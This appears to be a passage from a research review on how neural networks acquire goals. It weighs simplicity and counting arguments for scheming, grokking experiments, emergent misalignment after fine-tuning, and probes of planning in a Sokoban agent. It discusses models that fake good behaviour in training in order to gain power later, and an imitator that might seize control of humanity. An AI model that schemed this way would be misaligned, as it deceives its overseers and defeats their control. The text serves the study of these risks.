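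None of this requires an internal search. An agent could follow a heuristic such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way", and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimization. They define goal misgeneralization in terms of behaviour. The agent must get low reward, and, under Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, a goal must explain its behaviour better than a direct rule does. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to where its target used to be, and under 7% to a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

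### Which features become goals

Langosco and colleagues think "move right" was easier for the agent to learn than "get the coin", but they didn't measure the complexity of either goal separately. Their result therefore doesn't show that the agent learned "move right" because it is simpler. If we call the goal simple only because the agent learned it, we can't then use its simplicity to explain why the agent learned it.

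In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in their own mazes, where shape usually guided agents more than colour did. Neither feature is obviously shorter to describe, so description length in an ordinary language would not have predicted both results.

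Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or first one kind and then another. The objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in black, red or blue. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included unfamiliar colours and shapes, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs per pair. The choices were fairly coherent, since scores given to the objects based on three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

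Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value to an agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises those values, some faster than others, until the sum reaches a fixed level.

Suppose the fixed level is 10, every value starts at zero, and shape receives four-fifths of every increase. After training on red crosses, "cross" is worth 8 and "red" is worth 2. A black cross is already worth 8, so a second stage of training on black crosses adds only 1.6 to "cross" and 0.4 to "black". Red crosses are now worth 11.6 and black crosses 10, so the agent prefers its old target to its latest one.

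Brown and Young extended the data to 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects in the maze. Their model predicted the agents' preferences better than the alternatives they tried, although a version that left out the order of training did almost as well. All the agents used the same type of network, and Brown and Young ran each training sequence with only one random seed. Even so, the results are evidence against predicting a goal from simplicity alone, because what an agent had learned earlier affected what it valued later.

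### Learners trained on people

Cohen and Hutter restate an argument, which they credit to Krueger (2019), that a model trained to imitate people may not act as people do. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", because the human version has to include people's habits, limits and mistakes. At some point, the simplest description of certain human actions in the data will be that they accomplish X optimally. In a similar context, the imitator will then do what is optimal. The optimal way to accomplish X typically involves gaining complete control over humanity, so that every available resource can go toward X.

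Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data. Suppose a description of human limitations takes a million bits. A model of people as optimal planners omits that description, but needs one more bit per action than a good model of humans to correct its predictions. After a million actions the two models take the same number of bits, and beyond that the planner model takes more. A predictor could avoid these extra bits by expecting human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few, but it would then have to specify where to switch, which Cohen and Hutter consider a cumbersome model of the data. It would also be hard to assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognize which actions are optimal.

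They also argue that no human behaviour is optimal in the sense the argument requires. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is working hard, but is easy to tell apart from a planner that would first take over the world to make sure the paper turned out well.

I think the weakest step in Krueger's argument, at least as Cohen and Hutter present it, is this move from competent to optimal.

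A person who takes the shortest route to a shop makes the optimal choice among the available routes, and a short route-finding program predicts this well. That program searches only over routes, so seizing control of the roads is not among its options. To attempt something like that, the imitator would need a planner that searches far more options than the data justify.

Cohen and Hutter's reply is weakest in contexts that the data rarely cover. They argue that an advanced algorithm will probably make any small change that helps an explanation fit better. But mistakes in rare contexts add little to the loss, and a limited network might handle those contexts with a general planning routine it uses elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require such a routine, and that a system able to reason about optimization could use the same machinery to optimize. Cohen and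 Hutter answer that a planning routine inside a predictor only computes a plan, and that nobody has shown why any other part of the predictor would carry it out.

Their reply also applies only to learners trained by imitation. They accept that reinforcement learners are different, because training selects those learners' actions for reward rather than for resemblance to a person's. Developers of today's leading language models use both kinds of training.

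### How much a simpler goal saves

Many more goals fit the training data if a model can scheme, which means behaving well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model with almost any long-term goal might reason that it should score well now so that it can pursue that goal afterwards. Good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence of which goal the model had.

People draw two arguments from this. The counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because more schemers than non-schemers do well in training. The simplicity argument for scheming is that many goals would lead a model to scheme, so training can select a very simple one, whereas a model that pursues the intended goal has to represent that specific goal. Carlsmith examines both in his report *Scheming AIs* and warns against confusing them. Training may easily produce some goal from a large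 set even if no single goal in the set is simple.

He then estimates how much a simpler goal could save. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so each concept takes at most about a million parameters. If the simplest goal that leads to scheming takes only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal saves at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

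Even this is too much, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. Once the concept is part of the model's knowledge of the world, the goal only needs to point to it. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one in twenty billion of the model's parameters.

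These fractions are reassuring if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, the explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling. They are less reassuring if training resembles a random draw of weights. Each extra bit then halves the probability of a solution, so 50 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about 10^15, however large the model is. The importance of the saving therefore depends on why training favours simple solutions.

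If training very strongly favoured short goals, it should also produce the simplest possible long-term goal, even one with no connection to the task. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins ends up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. He is sceptical of such predictions and expects goals to have some connection to training. But if that connection makes a goal easier to adopt, it also makes the intended goal easier to adopt. Scheming may also take extra parameters, for instance to work out when to stop behaving well. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small.

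### The objection from generalization

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same kind of counting would predict that networks never generalize. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only fits its training data can do almost anything on new inputs. Far more functions are of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce one.

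They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answers on all 992 examples removes only about 4,300 of those digits. Almost none of the remaining functions add correctly, yet the trained network did well on new problems.

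Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fail on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on the held-out data, and their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing favours one over another.

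One reply is that the addition example counts functions, when it would be better to count weight settings. Simple functions tend to have far more parameter volume than complex ones, so counting weight settings can predict generalization where counting functions fails. This supports counting as a method, but it doesn't establish the conclusion about schemers, because nobody has measured the parameter volume of different goals.

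In CoinRun, the agent generalized well to new levels of the kind it had trained on, and it would have done so whether its goal was to reach the coin or to move right, so success on ordinary test data doesn't show that a model has learned the intended goal. But CoinRun also gives little support to arguments that count all possible goals. The agent learned to move right, which an observer could have guessed from the training levels, rather than some arbitrary goal that happened to fit them.

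*counting arguments in ai safety*, a later forum post, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is one-third if we choose its endpoints at random, one-half if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and one-quarter if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random goal".

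A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction under almost any way of choosing goals, unless someone built in very specific information. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would produce legs, but evolution produced legs without great difficulty. The difficulty of setting up a process that selects for the desired property is what matters. The author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train these systems. This seems a better conclusion than Belrose and Pope's "no evidence".

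### One goal or many drives

Belrose and Pope also question whether a model would have a distinct goal to count. In their view, a network learns many heuristics that activate in different contexts, and people may then describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Storing the goal separately, with general machinery that could pursue any goal, would be inefficient because the machinery couldn't specialize in the tasks at hand.

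They argue that even an explicit search may not pursue what its objective seems to describe. For example, a hospital system might use a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then pick the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits. This shows that the system's objective differs from the one its designers had in mind, but not that it lacks an objective, since it reliably picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

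Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris use the behavioural selection model they proposed in 2025 to compare single simple goals with mixtures of context-bound drives. Training acts on behaviour, so whatever produces high-scoring behaviour tends to gain influence over what the agent does. A single goal can produce such behaviour if the agent works out what the goal requires in each context, and a mixture can do equally well if each drive produces the right behaviour in its own contexts. When both score equally well, the outcome depends on which one training produces more easily.

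As with stored turns and a path-finder, the mixture is shorter than the single goal when there are few contexts but longer when there are many, unless some drives work in many contexts. Reasoning from a single goal also takes more computation each time the model acts. Brown and Young's agents look more like mixtures, since separate values for colours and shapes describe their choices well. But their task was only to reach an object in a small maze, so a single goal could have saved little space.

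## Experiments on when networks learn a general procedure

One general method can be easier to learn than many separate responses, depending on how many cases it has to cover. Researchers can test this in small networks, where they control the number of training examples or tasks and know in advance what a general method and a set of stored answers would look like. Most of the general methods in these experiments are fixed calculations, so the results are better evidence of whether training favors compact solutions than of whether it produces agents.

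### Late generalization on modular addition

In arithmetic modulo 113, sums start again from zero when they reach 113, as the hours on a clock do at 12. The full addition table covers 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. In 2022 Alethea Power and co-authors described training a small transformer on only some of the pairs in a table like this. The transformer soon gets all the training pairs right, while its answers to the other pairs are no better than guesses. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs climbs quickly to nearly 100%. Power and co-authors called this delayed improvement grokking.

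Neel Nanda and co-authors worked out what such a network computes after the change, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. Each possible answer c to the sum a + b then gets a score made up of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is a whole number that sets how far one step turns. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still gets 0.998, but with k = 20 it gets only 0.44, so adding the terms for a few values of k makes the right answer stand out. Scoring all 113 answers and picking the best looks a little like a search, but every classifier ends this way, and Hubinger and colleagues don't count most classifiers as optimizers.

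Storing the answers to 40% of the pairs takes about 35,000 bits, while a program for the addition rule takes one line of code. But the stored answers already fit the training data, so something other than training accuracy has to favour learning the rule.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change to weight decay. A network gives each possible answer a raw score. Even after it gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers. Higher scores generally need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit, meaning the part of a network that carries out one method, is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Under weight decay, training gradually strengthens efficient circuits and weakens inefficient ones. Grokking occurs if the general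 circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but develops more slowly.

A simulation showed that these conditions are enough to produce the delay. It replaced the circuits with two fixed tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training inputs, and used gradient descent to adjust how much each table counted. The delay appeared when the general table was more efficient and slower to strengthen. When the general table was less efficient, it never took over, and when both tables strengthened equally fast, there was no delay.

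A memorizing circuit has to store something for every new example, while a general circuit already handles new examples. As with the stored turns and the path-finder, there should be a dataset size at which the two methods are equally good. Varma and colleagues looked for this critical dataset size by training some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric calculation. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as the dataset grew, and the general ones did not. Results varied a lot between runs, and the most efficient memorizing networks did better than the general ones.

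The theory also predicted that a network that has already learned to add should lose its general ability if it then trains on a dataset below the critical size, because memorizing becomes the more efficient method again. Nobody had reported this effect before. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the pairs until it was perfect, then continued training it on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on all the other pairs fell almost to zero, and the strength of weight decay hardly affected the result. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above the estimated critical size, to look for an even mixture of the two circuits. At least six ended with partial generalization, one of them at 83% accuracy.

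The loss of a general method is important evidence for the simplicity argument because it shows that training does not always favour general methods. Training favours whatever is efficient for the data at hand, which is a list of memorised answers when there are few enough examples. Efficiency here also means small weights, which Vendrov distinguished from short programs, although in modular addition both criteria favour the same kind of solution.

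### What later work changed

Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, and guessed that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors often prevent networks from generalizing without weight decay. Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual 32-bit format, adding less than about a ten-millionth to 1 leaves it unchanged. As a network becomes more confident, the terms for wrong answers become so small relative to the term for the right one that rounding eliminates them. The loss is then exactly zero and learning stops. With a different function for turning scores into probabilities, networks grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same result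 and concludes that generalization doesn't require smaller weights.

Prieto and colleagues also explain the delay. Once a network fits its training data, most of each update scales up all its scores in proportion, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. When they removed this part of the update, networks generalized quickly, with no memorizing phase first. They also removed the delay by giving each number as a random 14-digit binary code, which makes the pairs harder to memorize.

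Other researchers still find a link between generalization and the size of the weights. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width generalized at a similar average weight size despite other differences in design. But *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes the earlier evidence for a weight-size threshold as purely observational, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that the general solution may be what allows the weights to shrink. The 2025 paper attributes grokking more to the size of each update relative to the weights.

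Details of training can decide which solution a network reaches. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that training on 20% of the addition pairs modulo 127 led to the trigonometric solution when the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, was 0.001 or 0.002, but to a memorizing solution when it was 0.005. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which the computer added numbers changed the outcome for a sixth of random starting points in a model with 12,000 weights. The overall rate of grokking did not detectably change, so a single run is poor evidence about whether a given setup tends to produce grokking.

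Networks can learn a general procedure without this delay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 runs on modular multiplication grokked, but networks learned a parity task without any delay. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division. The smaller models that succeeded generalized without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize all the training answers. Grokking began at roughly the size where models could memorize an equal amount of random data faster than they could learn division.

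Models memorize much faster when they have more spare capacity. By their fitted formula, a dataset that would fill half of a model's capacity takes about 3,100 passes to memorize, and one that would fill a tenth takes about 37. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which by their estimate take about 55,000 weights to store. The smallest models that solved the task had slightly fewer weights, so gradient descent had found something more compact than a list of the answers. Larger models have enough weights to memorize the answers, and they do so early in training because it is quicker.

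The same algorithm can occupy very different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in the layer they studied. A standard training method concentrated the trigonometric calculation in the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When they rescaled the updates so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the figure rose to 254, and test accuracy fell by about two percentage points. At a width of 2,048 neurons, the figures were 332 with the standard method and 2,046 with rescaling. The number of neurons in use would therefore be a poor measure of the length of the program a network has learned.

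The evidence on parameter volume also conflicts. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites findings that general solutions occupy a much larger share of weight settings than memorizing ones, which would explain why a network eventually drifts to them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) finds that a network that has grokked modular arithmetic sits in a narrow valley with little volume. Both could be right if there are very many narrow valleys, because the first result concerns the total volume of general solutions and the second only the volume around a trained network.

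### Varying the number of tasks

A language model given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, can often translate the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning: the model learns a task from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether in-context learning works for tasks absent from a model's training data. Each task was to multiply eight numbers by eight hidden coefficients and add up the results, with random noise added. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of one task and predicted each answer in turn. Between runs, the researchers varied the number of different tasks in the training data, up to about a million.

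The experiment compared the transformer with two methods. The memorizing method keeps a list of all the training rules and averages their predictions, giving most weight to the rules that best fit the examples so far. It does as well as any method can on the training rules but does badly on new ones. The general method, ridge regression, calculates the coefficients directly from the examples and is the best method for newly drawn rules.

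With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer performed like the memorizing method. With more rules, it moved toward ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more examples of each rule made the transformer more like ridge regression. Somewhat below that threshold, more examples made it less like ridge regression.

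A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, which suggests a limit on storage. If each weight stored one coefficient, the coefficients of all the rules at the threshold would fill roughly 12% of the weights in both models. But widening the larger model left its threshold unchanged. The transformer also did better on new rules than a version of the memorizing method that stores the rules imprecisely, so limited storage was not the whole explanation. Weight decay lowered the threshold, but performance got worse. Going from 8 to 32 coefficients raised the threshold only about fourfold, although the range of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

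### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict when a transformer will switch between a memorizing method and a general one. They base the prediction on how well each method fits the training data and how long its description is. One of their tasks uses urns that contain balls of eight colours in different proportions. The model sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the colour of the next. The memorizing method works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. The general method adds one to the count of each colour, so after 12 draws with 5 red balls it puts the chance of red at 6/20.

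The list of urns gets longer as the number of urns grows, but the counting rule stays the same. To estimate description length, they compressed the code and data for each method with several programs and took the smallest result. Their formula for the log odds of memorizing over generalizing is

γN^(1−α)ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2.

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much worse the general method predicts the training data, and K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and general methods. The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the model's predictions.

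The term subtracted at the end is a fixed penalty on the longer method, while the evidence for that method grows with training. The shorter method therefore dominates early, but with enough training the longer method's better fit can outweigh the penalty. A transformer may therefore generalize for a while and then go back to memorized tasks. Adding tasks increases the penalty and delays this return by a disproportionate amount. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed.

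The formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs on three kinds of task, including under conditions not used to fit it. For instance, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in regression and agreed with 92% of predictions in classification. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted complexity penalty fell as width increased. This is good quantitative evidence that training can trade fit against something like description length. However, Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings in which just two methods explain most of the behaviour, and they acknowledge that their assumed link between compressed code and difficulty for a transformer is too simple.

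Raventós and colleagues found that once the number of tasks is above the threshold, longer training brings a model ever closer to the general method. But Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift back toward memorizing in their urn task, even at high task diversity. Under their formula, this drift could take longer than any feasible experiment, so the two views are hard to tell apart in practice.

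Both studies support the main prediction of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, that variety in training favours methods that work out each case as it arises. They don't support the model's implication that, once training is long enough to build the general method, extra training helps both options equally and never changes which is better. In these experiments, extra training at moderate diversity makes the network go back to using stored tasks.

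The general method, ridge regression, is also less like search, in Vendrov's sense, than the memorizing method. The memorizing method compares thousands of stored rules with the examples, while ridge regression solves a set of equations, as Gauss–Jordan elimination does. Greater diversity therefore moved the transformer's behaviour away from search.

### Networks that learn to learn

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Jane Wang and co-authors trained a network to carry out reinforcement learning itself. The network was recurrent, so it could carry information from one step to the next, and its input included its last action and the reward it had received. They trained it on many problems of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. After its weights were frozen, it could still try out the machines in a new problem and settle on a good one, about as well as standard algorithms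 designed for the purpose.

In one version, one of ten machines paid 5 and the others paid much less. An eleventh machine also paid little, but the amount showed which machine paid 5. The network learned to play the eleventh machine first and then the machine that paid 5. A method that simply favours high payouts would not do this.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and co-authors found that such networks behaved almost identically to the mathematically best strategies on prediction and slot-machine tasks. The researchers also trained maps between the internal states of the networks and those of the ideal strategies, and found that one could approximately simulate the other. This shows that the networks had learned to keep track of the right information. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads and tails so far can be enough. The result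 does not show that the networks compared possible futures before acting, because training could have built in a good response to each combination of counts.

Johannes von Oswald and co-authors made a more specific claim about internals in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2023). Suppose a model has to predict y from x by finding weights w, given K examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K). Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error, with step size η, gives

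w = (η/K)(y₁x₁ + … + y_Kx_K).

The prediction for a new input x is therefore

(η/K)(y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_K(x_K·x)),

where x₁·x measures how similar x₁ is to x. A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can compute exactly this. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers in proportion to the similarity. Von Oswald and co-authors wrote down weights that do so, then trained one-layer models on such problems and found that they closely matched the construction. Deeper models matched several steps of a modified form of gradient descent.

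It is much less certain that ordinary language models do this. Raventós and colleagues noted that more experiments were needed to show that trained transformers match the proposed constructions. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Lingfeng Shen and co-authors objected that the supporting experiments trained models specifically for in-context learning, and that the hand-built weights don't resemble those of real language models. When they compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B with actual gradient descent on the same examples, the two methods changed the model's outputs in different ways and differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples.

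A network that runs gradient descent internally doesn't thereby have a goal about the world. The process meets the 2019 definition of optimization, since it searches over possible values of w and scores them by an error it computes. But the options it compares are explanations of the examples, and it ends when the network outputs a prediction. Nothing in it would lead the network to change the examples to make them easier to predict. Wang's slot-machine players come closer to agents, because they choose actions that affect their rewards, but good play alone doesn't show that they represent reward as an objective.

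### Shortcuts in place of step-by-step simulation

A short program may also be a poor guide to what a network learns if the program takes many steps to run. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu and co-authors studied automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a sequence. One example reads 0s and 1s and flips a switch at each 1. The program for this is a short loop, but running it on 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 sequential steps, and a transformer has far fewer layers than that.

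Liu and co-authors proved that a transformer can always simulate an automaton with far fewer layers than steps. One layer can combine the effects of each pair of neighbouring steps, the next can combine those pairs into fours, and so on, so about ten layers cover 1,000 steps. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. For instance, a network can find the final position of the switch by counting all the ones at once and checking whether the total is odd. Ordinary training found such shortcuts for a wide variety of automata. They were very accurate on sequences like those in training but often failed on longer ones or on sequences with a different proportion of ones.

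The shortcut is a general procedure, since it covers far more sequences than the network could store, but it is not the shortest program. The network had too few layers to run the shortest program. The same limit would apply to an internal search that takes many steps in a row.

### A general solution that is easier than a narrow one

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and co-authors produced the same effect in smaller open models using other data, such as bad medical advice, and up to 40% of those models' answers were misaligned. A model could have fitted the medical data by giving bad advice only about medicine. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment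 is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and co-authors investigated why training produced the general solution instead.

Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not produce the narrow solution, but penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine did, which shows that the model could represent it. For a weight change of a given size, the general solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one, so it was more efficient in much the same sense as in the work on grokking. It also lost less accuracy when the researchers added random noise to the weight change. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution moved back toward the general one.

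This supports the idea that training can produce a broad disposition because it is simpler than a restricted one, even though nobody asked for the broad one. "Give bad advice" is a shorter instruction than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". But the models had already read a lot of text by and about malicious people, so they may already have had a general tendency toward malice that was easy to strengthen. The same data might not favour the broad disposition in a network trained from scratch. The experiments also measure only how widely a behaviour spreads and how easily training produces it, so they don't show whether the models pursue any goal when they give these answers.

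## What has been found inside networks trained on games and mazes

Games and puzzles are good places to look for an internal search because many require planning, and researchers can work out the correct plan and compare it with what a network computes. They do this by reading the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass on while it processes an input, or by changing those numbers and observing the effect.

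### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. One of the networks below holds 32 numbers for each square of a game board. For each possible answer, such as "the next box here will leave to the left", a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. With five possible answers it has only 160 weights, so it can do little computation of its own.

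If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read. Researchers usually train a second probe on the raw input for comparison, since some facts are easy to predict from the board alone. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A player's next few moves depend on the position, so a probe may be able to predict them from activations that merely describe the position, even if the network chooses each move by a heuristic.

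Researchers test whether an agent uses the information a probe finds by changing the agent's activations. Adding the probe's weights for "left" to the activations at a square makes the probe output "left" there. If the agent then pushes the box left, those activations affect its choice. Almost any disturbance can change behaviour, so a good experiment also checks that adding random numbers of similar size has less effect.

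A probe and an intervention can together establish that a network has a plan and acts on it, but search requires more than a plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. Its definition of search also requires several candidate plans and a comparison of their predicted outcomes.

### Sokoban and time to think

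In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and co-authors trained a recurrent network on this game by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the rules. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

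Guez and co-authors found that the agent solved more levels when it had to stand still and look at the same board for the first several steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design and report that six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 lowered it slightly. The extra time mainly helped the agent avoid placing its first box too early and blocking the rest of the level.

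The agent also gives itself extra time by walking in a circle before a move it can't undo. The plan that a probe reads from its activations changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers added an action for standing still and penalized it less than moving, the agent did more of its waiting that way, which suggests that the circles are a way to wait.

### Plans that researchers can read and edit

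Extra time would help an agent that searches, but it might also help one that relies on complicated heuristics. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans inside an agent of this design that solved 97.3% of new levels. For each square, they trained probes to predict which way the next box would leave it and from which direction the player would next enter it.

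Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about nine times in ten. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score rather than accuracy. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most cases of a direction and rarely reports that direction wrongly. For boxes, the probe on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the four directions. The same kind of probe on the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

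Drawn on the board, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, which resembles an algorithm called bidirectional search. Some early routes are impossible, for example because the player can't get behind the box, and longer routes then replace them. If two boxes have routes to the same target, one route later changes to a different target.

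These descriptions come from selected examples, but Bush and colleagues also ran a more systematic test. They built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box next to a target at its entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target seals the corridor. If the plan grows backward from the far end, a longer corridor should take more time to plan. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long.

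To test whether the agent uses its plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for a direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same, with random weights | Box goes the long route | Same, with random weights |
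|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely between sets of random weights. The trained probes still do much better in nearly every case, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes decode.

Editing is harder in ordinary levels. On the hardest set, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5%. Some edits failed because the agent would not push a box into a place from which the box could never reach a target. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan. Edits to the player's path rarely worked, at 7.1% and 20.7% by the same two measures, probably because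 this part of the plan matters only when the player isn't pushing a box, according to the group's later work.

The agent's planning also fails in odd ways. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through a level, opening a shorter route, the agent only sometimes changed its plan. In levels with no player on the board, it still built routes from boxes to targets, and in some of these levels the finished plan later vanished.

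A probe's findings depend on what the researcher thinks to look for. Bush and colleagues also tried probes for targets such as "the action in three steps" and "the action in four steps", which did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent stores its plan by board location rather than as an ordered list of moves. Du and Chung gave a team of AI research agents the trained Sokoban agent without the published results (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026). The AI researchers recovered 75.8% of the findings on average, but never the bidirectional planning. This suggests that the plans are much easier to find than the algorithm that produces them, although the check is not fully independent because Chung also worked on the original study.

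### The planning circuit

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this algorithm from the weights. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, which is a map of the board with one number on every square. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and 59 of them mark future paths. For instance, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed right.

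The network builds a plan in these channels as follows.

1. One set of weights detects boxes, targets and the player, and marks the first squares of a path next to them.
2. Another set extends each path by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weights for going straight are larger than weights for turning, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path. These can also spread back along it and erase its last few squares, so that a different path can grow.
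4. Where paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the others.

The extension weights encode where a box ends up when the player pushes it, which is a small part of the game's rules. In the simplicity argument's terms, this is part of an environment model, and the network learned it from reward alone.

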